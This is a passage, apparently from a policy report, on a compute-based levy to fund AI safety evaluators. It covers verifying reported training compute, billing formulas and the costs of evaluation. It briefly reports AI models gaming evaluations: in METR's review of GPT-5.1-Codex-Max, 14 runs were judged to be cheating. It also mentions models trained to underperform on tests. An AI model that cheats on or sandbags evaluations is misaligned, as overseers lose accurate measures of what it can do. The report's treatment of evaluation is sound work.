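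Ansari describes proof-of-learning, a formal method for checking a reported training run. The developer regularly records the weights and which data it used, and a verifier replays parts of the run to see whether the results match the records. Ansari judges that versions strong enough to resist a determined cheat still need research. Three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include rerunning declared work. A levy auditor could do a simpler version now if the developer cooperated.

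The rerun needs as many chips as the original, because utilisation depends on cluster size. Ten minutes on 500,000 chips would cost about $170,000 at $2 an hour. A short rerun also leaves out interruptions, and an auditor who ignored them would have overestimated the Beam run's operations by about 17 per cent. A 30 per cent understatement would stand out despite an error of that size, and the auditor could reduce the error by using the log of interruptions. The developer might deliberately slow its chips during the rerun, so the auditor should also check the speed against the original timestamps and similar runs elsewhere.

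### Benchmark scores and whistleblowers

Models trained with more compute generally predict text better and tend to score higher on standard tests, or benchmarks. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could work backwards from a model's scores and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported training compute. This check requires no confidential information, and a regulator could run it on any model it can use.

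The result would be very rough. Erben and colleagues find that training compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on a single one. Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given score. If learning from a teacher model saves the factor of ten that Pistillo and Villalobos allow for, an honest developer could look like one that had underreported its compute tenfold. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. An unexpected score would be a good reason to question the developer, but not a sufficient basis for billing it.

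A whistleblower could expose an understatement of any size, including one supported by forged logs. An engineer who watched the run would know that the chips weren't at 19.5 per cent utilisation, and might have messages or screenshots to prove it. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. A levy created by a separate law would probably need its own whistleblower provision, and the EU has limited power to protect an employee who works in California. An authority also can't plan its audits around tips.

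The table applies each check to the three false returns, assuming that the developer changed both of its estimates to match.

| Check | 30 per cent | Twofold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's two estimates | No | No | No |
| Energy records | No | No | Yes |
| Cloud provider's records | No | No | Yes |
| Financial accounts and chip ledger | No | No | Yes |
| Benchmark scores | No | No | Possibly |
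| Training logs and a rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Only the rerun reliably exposes the two smaller lies, but it is expensive. The authority could therefore use the cheaper checks on every return each year and choose a few training runs at random for a full audit.

### Undeclared runs

If a developer doesn't declare a training run, the authority has no figure to check and has to start by finding out who has the chips. Erben and colleagues propose a register of large computing clusters and their owners, built from company announcements, compulsory disclosure and chip makers' sales records. They also suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use large amounts of computing power, as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering.

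The minimum size for registering a cluster would have to suit the levy. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters that could perform 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. But 25,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete 10^26 operations in under four months. A levy that used the American threshold of 10^26 operations would need to register clusters about a quarter of the size set in the order.

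Registers also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. They expect that many of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images can help find data centres. One classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller facilities are harder to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, whereas large ones need distinctive cooling towers. The 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an owner who tried might hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

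Even so, a run above the American threshold would be hard to hide in a small building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than nine months to complete 10^26 operations. It could complete 10^25, the EU threshold, in about a month, so an EU levy would be easier to evade this way.

A greater risk is probably that a developer records a training run in a known data centre as something else. An audit of the chip ledger could reveal the run, and so could benchmark scores if the developer released a model too strong for the compute it had declared. An authority can't test a model it doesn't know about, so it might discover one kept for internal use only through the ledger or a whistleblower.

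A developer could also spread training across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but it isn't clear whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

### What meters in the hardware could add

Energy records, invoices and ledgers all show how long the chips ran. A meter inside the chip could count the operations it performed, so an auditor could check utilisation without rerunning any of the training.

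Ansari assesses 20 hardware-level mechanisms, ranging from already usable to speculative. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record floating-point operations, memory use and traffic between chips. In the example, they would show that the claim of 27 per cent utilisation was false. However, NVIDIA designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering, and they are accessible through the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers them the cheapest option and suitable for domestic regulation where companies cooperate, but the weakest against a company determined to cheat.

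A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. The processor would erase its secret keys if someone tried to open the enclosure. No working version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started now, it would be widely available between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

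The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates of what verification would take, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. But these are for systems that rival states could use to check on each other. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid costs to attack mainly through software, and thinks existing security techniques could in principle stop them. A levy meter would only have to make cheating more expensive than paying the levy, which at the illustrative rate is a small share of the cost of training.

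The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes a simpler option, a tamper-detecting power meter that could be added to existing chips and read remotely. The meter can't identify the computation a chip performs, so it would not reveal a false utilisation figure. But it would give an auditor an independent count of chip-hours when a company runs its own data centres and no outside cloud provider can supply one.

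A meter that counts operations still wouldn't show which ones are chargeable, because its total would include recomputation, tests and answers to users, all of which the closed list exempts. The auditor would have to match the meter's readings to individual jobs in the ledger. Secure areas within a chip could eventually certify what each job was, but Ansari reports that the current versions don't work across several AI chips, and the largest runs use many thousands.

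### What an authority could do under existing law

The European Commission could already carry out several of these checks on models covered by the AI Act. Under its power to request information, it could ask for both compute estimates, the data behind them and the energy figures. It could probably also ask for training logs and chip ledgers if it needed them to assess compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate models itself, which would provide the benchmark scores. It doesn't need new powers to build a register from public sources or satellite images.

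Those powers exist to enforce the AI Act, so a levy law would have to allow the Commission to use them for billing. The enforcement powers listed in the Commission's guidelines don't include entering a data centre, so an auditor would need the developer's consent to rerun part of a training run. A levy law should include a right to inspect.

Making cloud companies report their customers' usage, or chip makers report their sales, would also take new legislation. Erben and colleagues think that gathering the data would be feasible, because cloud companies already hold much of it, but that the legal side would be harder. They estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, especially the United States. An American federal levy would have less difficulty because, as Egan and Heim note, most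 cloud providers are in the United States.

Erben and colleagues suggest that, until such agreements exist, developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data to prove compliance. The high assumed utilisation would give them a strong reason to do so. In the example, it would raise the bill from $20 million to $31 million, and the developer could avoid the extra $11 million by submitting the cloud company's records and its own logs, wherever the data centre was. A developer that owns its data centres could instead have an independent accountant certify the chip ledger.

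## Turning operations into a bill

Once an authority trusts each developer's count, it can work out what each one owes. The examples have used a rate of one dollar per 10^20 operations, or $1 million per 10^26, because it makes the arithmetic easy. To set a real rate, the authority would work back from what evaluation costs.

### How much money to raise

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which includes writing standards as well as testing models. CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The think tank estimates that a bare-bones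 version would need $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a larger agency, "CAISI+", that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, partly for a computing facility secure enough to hold developers' model weights. Spread over five years, the set-up cost would add $31 million to $55 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that a draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, while the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling currently allows.

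Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That implies a British budget of just under $90 million. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. The EU has far less capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

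The examples below assume a budget of $84 million. Under a fixed formula each bill is proportional to the budget, so each developer would owe 31 per cent of the amount shown if the budget were $26 million, and 185 per cent if it were $155 million. If Congress granted the $27 million, the levy would only have to cover the remaining $57 million, and each bill would be about a third smaller.

### Four formulas

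Five hypothetical developers did chargeable training this year. Developer A used 5 × 10^26 operations, B used 2 × 10^26, C used 1.2 × 10^26, D used 4 × 10^25 and E used 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 8.75 × 10^26. In the formulas, S is the sum to raise, F is a developer's chargeable operations and T is the threshold F must exceed for a developer to pay.

- Proportional to operations: bill = S × F ÷ (the total F of all payers).
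- By bands: bill = S × the developer's shares ÷ all payers' shares. The law would set the number of shares for each band. Here a developer has 1 share if it used up to 10^26 operations, 4 shares from there up to 3 × 10^26, and 10 shares above that.
- By orders of magnitude: bill = S × log(F ÷ T) ÷ (the total of log(F ÷ T) for all payers). The logarithm counts tenfold steps above the threshold, so it is 1 for a developer at ten times the threshold and 2 for one at a hundred times.
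- Equal shares: bill = S ÷ the number of payers.

With a threshold of 10^25, developer A did 57 per cent of the operations, so under the proportional formula it pays $48 million of the $84 million. The logarithmic formula uses the logarithm of each developer's multiple of the threshold. A is at 50 times the threshold, and the logarithm of 50 is 1.70. The five logarithms add up to 4.86, so A pays 35 per cent, or $29.4 million.

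Comparing these bills with training costs requires a price for training, and published figures differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues put 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million, or about $70 million for 10^26. Renting H100 chips at $2 an hour and running them at 40 per cent utilisation would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a purchase price of $24,000 to $48,000 for an H100, including its share of servers and networking, and assumes that hardware loses 36 per cent of its value each year. At the middle of that price range, first-year depreciation is about $1.50 per chip-hour, or $104 million for 10^26 operations, before electricity and staff.

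A round figure of $100 million per 10^26 operations is in the middle of the three estimates. All three use chips and prices from 2025 or earlier, so training on the newest hardware probably costs less. If the true cost were $50 million, the levy's share of training cost would double.

The round figure of $100 million per 10^26 operations also simplifies the tables, because a rate of $9.6 million per 10^26 operations is then 9.6 per cent of training cost. Each cell below gives the bill in millions of dollars, followed in brackets by a number that is both the rate in millions of dollars per 10^26 operations and the bill as a percentage of training cost.

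| Developer | Operations | Training cost | Proportional | Bands | Logarithm | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | 48.0 (9.6) | 42.0 (8.4) | 29.4 (5.9) | 16.8 (3.4) |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | 19.2 (9.6) | 16.8 (8.4) | 22.5 (11.2) | 16.8 (8.4) |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | 11.5 (9.6) | 16.8 (14.0) | 18.7 (15.6) | 16.8 (14.0) |
| D | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | 3.8 (9.6) | 4.2 (10.5) | 10.4 (26.0) | 16.8 (42.0) |
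| E | 1.5 × 10^25 | $15 million | 1.4 (9.6) | 4.2 (28.0) | 3.0 (20.3) | 16.8 (112) |

Under equal shares, developer E would owe more than it spent on training. The proportional formula avoids this by charging everyone the same rate, but that rate is nearly ten times the illustrative one, which weakens the earlier conclusion about avoidance. Few developers would rearrange their work to save 1.4 per cent of training costs, but a levy of nearly 10 per cent would give them a much stronger reason to label a run as an exempt experiment.

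Bands require less precise counts of operations. B and C, for example, pay the same although B did two thirds more training. Bands also make bills jump at the boundaries. If C cut its run from 1.2 × 10^26 to exactly 10^26 operations, it would drop into the lowest band and its bill would fall from $16.8 million to $4.9 million.

The logarithmic formula favours large developers. If developer A doubled its training to 10^27 operations, its bill would rise from $29.4 million to $32.6 million, whereas under the proportional formula it would rise from $48 million to $61 million. The logarithm also has to be measured from a stated reference point, here the threshold. Taking the logarithm of the raw operation count instead would give the five developers values between 25.2 and 26.7 and bills between $16.3 million and $17.3 million, which is nearly the same as equal shares.

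### Raising the threshold to 10^26

With the American threshold, D and E pay nothing and the other three cover the whole $84 million.

| Developer | Proportional | Bands | Logarithm | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.2 (10.2) | 46.7 (9.3) | 54.4 (10.9) | 28.0 (5.6) |
| B | 20.5 (10.2) | 18.7 (9.3) | 23.4 (11.7) | 28.0 (14.0) |
| C | 12.3 (10.2) | 18.7 (15.6) | 6.2 (5.1) | 28.0 (23.3) |

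The change is modest under the proportional formula, because D and E together had been paying only $5.3 million. Under equal shares, it adds $11.2 million to each remaining bill.

The logarithmic formula charges A much less than the proportional one when the threshold is 10^25, but more when it is 10^26. A logarithm rises steeply from zero just above the threshold, so C, at 1.2 times the threshold, has hardly any weight, and A, at five times, has nine times as much. A legislature that chose the logarithmic formula to spare the largest developers could lose that effect by raising the threshold.

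Under the proportional formula, a developer that crosses the threshold suddenly owes a large sum. A sixth developer that used 1.01 × 10^26 operations would owe $9.2 million, but if it trained 1 per cent less it would owe nothing. The legislature could remove this jump by charging only for operations above the threshold, much as Sammet and Wale's data tax has an exempt minimum. The rate would then be $16.2 million per 10^26 chargeable operations, and C would owe $3.2 million, B $16.2 million and A $64.6 million. A's bill would rise by $13.4 million, which is a lot to charge for the sake of firms that may never come close to the threshold, but developers would lose their strongest reason to stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25. The exemption would have to apply once a year to each corporate group, or developers would claim it for every subsidiary.

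### When the largest developer reports too little

Suppose developer A reports 3.5 × 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^26, a 30 per cent understatement, which is the most the European Commission's margin of error would allow. The threshold is 10^25 operations and the formula is proportional.

| Developer | Bill with a true return | Bill after A's false return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $48.00 million | $40.55 million | −$7.45 million |
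| B | $19.20 million | $23.17 million | +$3.97 million |
| C | $11.52 million | $13.90 million | +$2.38 million |
| D | $3.84 million | $4.63 million | +$0.79 million |
| E | $1.44 million | $1.74 million | +$0.30 million |

The other four each pay 21 per cent more. With a threshold of 10^26, only B and C would make up the difference, and each would pay 22 per cent more.

In this example, a fixed budget roughly halves Developer A's gain from cheating. A under-reported its count by 30 per cent but cut its bill by only 15.5 per cent, because its false return raised the rate that all the developers pay, including A. If the law fixed the rate at $9.6 million per 10^26 operations instead of fixing the budget, A would save the full 30 per cent, or $14.4 million. The other developers' bills would stay the same, and the evaluators would lose that $14.4 million.

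Bills change less under the other formulas. With the logarithm, A would save $1.8 million and the others would pay about 3 per cent more. With equal shares nothing would change, nor would it with bands, since A would still be above 3 × 10^26. But if A understated its count by 40 per cent, it would fall into the middle band and save $18 million, and B and C would each pay $7.2 million more. With bands, honest errors matter little unless a count is near a boundary, so an authority using them should audit the developers just below each boundary.

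### A unit that grows several times a year

Levies on physical quantities usually need an inflation adjustment, as the American air-permit fee does. A fixed charge per operation would instead raise too much over time, because the number of operations grows much faster than prices.

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Epoch AI puts the growth of the largest runs at 4.6 times a year. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Each year, spending on hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled, computing speed per dollar is improving by a factor of about 1.3, and runs are getting perhaps 13 per cent longer. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about 4.4 times a year.

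Broader measures show slower but still rapid growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An individual payer's computing capacity can grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, about 17 times as much in two years, although much of that capacity is used to answer users' questions and would not be chargeable.

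The table shows what happens to the five-developer levy if, each year, total operations grow by a factor of 4.6 and the cost of an operation falls by a factor of 1.3. The middle columns keep the first year's rate of $9.6 million per 10^26 operations. The last two use a rate recalculated each year to raise $84 million.

| Year | Revenue at the fixed rate | Fixed rate as share of training cost | Rate that still raises $84 million, per 10^26 | Share of training cost |
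|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $84 million | 9.6% | $9.6 million | 9.6% |
| 2 | $386 million | 12.5% | $2.1 million | 2.7% |
| 3 | $1.8 billion | 16.2% | $450,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 | $8.2 billion | 21.1% | $99,000 | 0.2% |

The fixed rate has two problems. It raises almost a hundred times the budget by the fourth year, and it takes a growing share of training costs because the charge per operation stays the same while operations get cheaper. Even with growth of 2.5 times a year rather than 4.6, it would bring in $1.3 billion in the fourth year. The illustrative rate of $1 million per 10^26 would raise only $8.75 million from the five developers now, but it would raise the full $84 million after about a year and a half of growth at 4.6 times a year.

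A legislature should therefore fix the budget, or a method for setting it, and let the authority calculate the rate each year. New York already charges insurers this way. With a floating rate, bills stay the same if everyone's training grows at the same pace, and the levy soon becomes a small part of the cost of training. A statutory ceiling on the total would protect developers from unlimited growth in the authority's budget.

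A floating rate makes it harder for developers to plan, because each developer's bill depends on how much its competitors train, which they keep secret. The authority could publish a provisional rate at the start of the year, based on the forecasts developers file when they commit chips to a run. If those forecasts added up to 8.75 × 10^26 operations, the authority would announce a rate of $9.6 million per 10^26 operations and carry any surplus or shortfall into the following year's budget.

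Compute prices for small runs have also fallen. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that 10^23 operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $100 million per 10^26, the same number would cost about $100,000. As prices fall, smaller organisations can afford enough operations to cross a low, fixed threshold.

### How many models are above the thresholds

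The most detailed public count, by Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and lists 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, plus 22 more that might have. The researchers consider only nine of the 33 estimates precise. For several others, they estimated compute from scores on standard tests, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26 operations. If the United States had imposed an $84 million levy in mid-2025 with a threshold of 10^26 and the proportional formula, xAI would have paid $63 million and Anthropic $21 million. OpenAI, whose largest estimated model was GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, would probably have paid nothing. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 could have taken as few as 5 × 10^25 operations, in which case xAI would have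 paid all $84 million.

More developers have passed 10^26 since then, but there is no equally careful count of them. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI counts a model and everything built on it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. It leaves out models that companies never announce.

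The true figure may be nearer the low end. Epoch AI's main projection assumes 18 per cent more notable models each year, but Stanford HAI found that companies released fewer in 2025 than in 2024 and that a small number of organisations increasingly dominate the frontier. However, Stanford HAI also found that developers are publishing less about training, which makes any outside count less complete.

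Forecasts for the European threshold vary even more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models. A levy that split a fixed budget equally among models would be impossible to plan with a range that wide.

The number of payers grows more slowly than the number of models. Epoch AI's 33 models come from about a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. In a statement on *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that they had assumed a similar number, 5 to 15 providers, would be covered. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop matching that number.

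In the example, if developers D and E's training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, D would cross 10^26 operations in about seven months and E in about fifteen. A fixed threshold therefore adds payers automatically, which lowers the bills of the firms already paying but gives the authority more small returns to check.

### Rules for moving the thresholds

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At the current pace, it would have to double roughly every six months to keep selecting that group, so they suggest reviewing it twice a year.

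They also discuss linking the threshold to the largest known run, for instance by keeping it ten times lower. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but they warn that developers couldn't plan around it and that leading companies might disclose information strategically to influence it. In a levy, it could also leave one developer with the whole bill. If developer A trained with 2 × 10^27 operations next year while the other four did the same as before, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. B would be exactly at the threshold and so not above it, and A would have to pay the full $84 million alone. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, A would pay $72.4 million. A would therefore have one more reason to understate its largest run, which could shift part of the bill to the other developers.

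By contrast, if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, a threshold meant to catch dangerous capabilities would have to fall. Erben and colleagues accept this but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many older models.

The European Commission describes the EU's threshold of 10^25 as "currently under review". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models might soon exceed the threshold.

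The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow its threshold only to rise. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations that arise later. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about 21-fold in the two years the bill allows between reviews. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold so far that only one or two firms were left to pay a levy, it would take a new law to lower it.

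In California, the legislature decides whether to change the definitions in SB 53, including the compute threshold. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether those definitions still fit current technology and recommend changes. An annual review suits a levy because the authority could announce the threshold and the provisional rate together.

A levy would also change how developers lobby over the threshold. Without one, no developer gains much from keeping its smaller competitors covered. With a levy that funds a fixed budget, every firm that drops out adds to the bills of the rest, so A, B and C would want the threshold to stay low, while D and E would want it to rise. The debate over which models deserve safety duties would become partly a debate over money. The legislature could avoid this by setting two thresholds, one for safety duties based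 on risk, and one for the levy based on how many payers it needs and how small a bill is worth collecting.

### Charging per model, per developer or per year

Charging for each model above the threshold makes little difference under the proportional formula, as long as a ledger counts each operation once. The other formulas depend heavily on what counts as a separate model. With equal shares per model, OpenAI would have owed $20.4 million for its eight models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and Inflection, a much smaller company, would have owed $5.1 million for two. With equal shares per developer, each of the dozen companies would have owed $7 million.

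The logarithmic formula has the same problem. Developer A's single run of 5 × 10^26 operations has a weight of 1.70. If A had split the work into two models of 2.5 × 10^26 operations each, their weights would add up to 2.80, and A's share of the budget would rise from 35 to 47 per cent for the same amount of training. Developers would therefore argue that everything they make is one model. Splitting would not change what a developer owes under the proportional formula or under Sammet and Wale's data tax.

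The authority could avoid this problem by adding up all the chargeable operations in a corporate group's ledger for the period and sending the group one bill.

The length of the period matters more, because developers don't complete a large run every year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments before committing to a large run, and the closed list exempts experiments if nothing from them is kept. If the authority charged for each calendar year separately, a developer would owe nothing for a year without a large run.

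Suppose developer A does no chargeable training next year and the others repeat this year's. The remaining total is 3.75 × 10^26 operations, so the rate rises from $9.6 million to $22.4 million per 10^26. B's bill goes from $19.2 million to $44.8 million because of A's decision. A pays nothing, though its existing model is still on the market and evaluators may still be testing it. If none of the five developers did any chargeable training in a given year, the charge would raise no money.

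The authority could reduce these swings by charging each developer for its average annual operations over the past three years. The House bill already uses a period of this length, classing a frontier developer as large based on its total revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. Each operation would then appear in three annual bills at a third of its weight, so developers would still pay for it only once.

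If all five developers had trained the same amount in each of the previous three years and A then skipped a year, A's average would be 3.33 × 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Bill in a normal year | A skips a year, annual count | A skips a year, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $48.0 million | $0 | $39.5 million |
| B | $19.2 million | $44.8 million | $23.7 million |
| C | $11.5 million | $26.9 million | $14.2 million |
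| D | $3.8 million | $9.0 million | $4.7 million |
| E | $1.4 million | $3.4 million | $1.8 million |

The other four bills rise by 24 per cent instead of 133 per cent. In practice, those developers' training compute would probably be growing, so their averages would rise while A's stayed the same, and they would pay more of the cost than the table shows.

Averaging makes the levy slower to reflect changes in training compute. A company that trains its first model with 5 × 10^26 operations would be billed as if it had used 1.67 × 10^26, and the established firms would cover the difference for that year. A company that stops training would still owe for its last run for two more years and might run out of money before paying. The law could make the remaining instalments due at once when a developer closes or sells its AI business.

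## Whether training compute tracks the work of evaluation

In the example of five developers, A used 57 per cent of the training compute and paid $48 million of the $84 million budget. If the levy is meant to recover the cost of evaluation, that bill is right only if A's models caused about 57 per cent of the evaluators' work. Evaluators publish little about what a single evaluation costs, but enough to show where the money goes.

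### What evaluators do

The fullest public account of evaluation work is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Much of the work comes before there is a model to test. Staff write the tasks and the software that scores them. They then pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. Staff then calculate the average time taken by those who succeed.

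When a model becomes available, staff set up access to it. For an unreleased model, this includes controlling who can use it and working around faults in a new interface. They try the model on a small practice set of tasks and adjust its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart them because equipment fails or tasks need repairs. Software and people then search the runs for cheating, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

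METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, took a lot of work even though METR considered the model a small step beyond GPT-5. According to its dated log, METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests, and two days later it sent OpenAI a draft report. An automated monitor had flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff read all 27 and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also graded ten attempts at two long programming projects, checked 81 transcripts for signs that the model was hiding its abilities or tampering with the tests, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training.

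### Where the money goes

The Institute for Progress budget for CAISI, the US government's testing centre, includes $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. At the think tank's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical post, including overheads, these sums would pay for about 70 and 39 people. Computing gets only 8 per cent of the cost of personnel and overheads, which works out at about $5.7 million of the $84 million total.

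A separate estimate gives a similar figure. The Federation of American Scientists cites researchers who think a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, running that cluster all year would cost between $2.2 million and $9 million. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs.

Academic projects disclose more about what they pay to run models, and most of their bills are small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one AI agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees to the model's provider. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, reports a total cost of $11,364 to develop its benchmark. Running nine systems on the 222 tasks in *Video2World* (2026) cost about $9,700 in fees and took 1,044 hours of the agents' time.

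Evaluation costs vary a lot with the type of task. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, costs several hundred dollars. A version with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. These figures exclude salaries, and a government test of a model's cyberattack skills or weapons expertise would probably need longer and more complicated tasks.

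The same method gives a rough cost for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, although the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million. If a million tokens cost $1 on average, 1,000 attempts would cost $5,000 at 5 million tokens each and $32,000 at 32 million. METR doesn't say how many people worked on the evaluation, but five people working for two weeks would cost about $70,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate, at least twice as much as the tokens.

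Having people attempt the same tasks for comparison can cost more than either. The Decoder reported that METR has assumed $150 an hour for skilled work. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost. The table applies both figures to a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, with one person attempting each task once and a model attempting it six times.

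| Length of each task | Human comparison | Running one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $30,000 | $5,400 |
| 16 hours | $240,000 | $43,200 |
| 40 hours | $600,000 | $108,000 |

Evaluators pay for the human comparison once, but they pay for the runs each time they test a model. By the sixth model, the runs have cost more in total than the human comparison. METR needs more than one successful attempt per task to get a reliable average, so its actual human costs are probably higher. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead.

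Some evaluations also require the evaluator to store the model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists warns that no existing data centre or AI company could stop a hostile state from stealing them. It recommends a facility with no connection to outside networks for the most sensitive work, and computers provided by national laboratories for the rest. The cost of building the facility doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train the models stored there.

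### Fixed costs and costs that one model causes

Some of these costs would be the same whether evaluators tested three models a year or thirty. Others depend on the model or on the company that made it.

| Cost | What causes it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests and standards | Having a testing programme | $24.6 million a year |
| Secure facility | Having a testing programme | Part of a set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million |
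| Human comparison | Each new set of tasks | $240,000 for 100 tasks of 16 hours, in the example |
| Access, running and review | Each model tested | At least one to two weeks, plus computing |
| Review of a company's internal safety | Each developer | Two to three months for each of METR's 2026 exercises |

Evaluators' work on companies has grown. Between October 2025 and September 2026, METR published evaluation reports on three models and at least seven other pieces of work done with developers, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of how well Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. A developer can create this kind of work in a year when it trains no large models.

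The Institute for Progress budget gives a rough upper limit on the costs that particular models cause. Its four groups of tasks cost $52 million before support staff, overheads, contracting and computing, which bring the total to $84 million. Monitoring and running evaluations accounts for $13.7 million of the $52 million, or 26 per cent. With a proportional share of the extras, that becomes about $22 million. If evaluators spent the whole computing budget on running models, it would be about $26 million. Both totals are probably too high, because the $13.7 million also pays for tracking foreign AI development and working with intelligence agencies.

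At least two thirds of the budget is therefore fixed or nearly so. Under the proportional formula, developer A pays $48 million, about twice the cost of the model-specific work for all five developers combined. That does not make the bill unfair, because someone has to pay the fixed costs and the work records can't show who should pay them. The legislature has to divide them on other grounds, such as which firms can afford to pay.

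Even the fixed costs depend partly on how capable models are. The Institute for Progress expects that a finished test can run for many years without major changes. But METR moved to a larger set of tasks in early 2026, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If tests need replacing that quickly, the cost of building them will recur, and developers of the most capable models will have caused much of it.

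### What makes one evaluation more work than another

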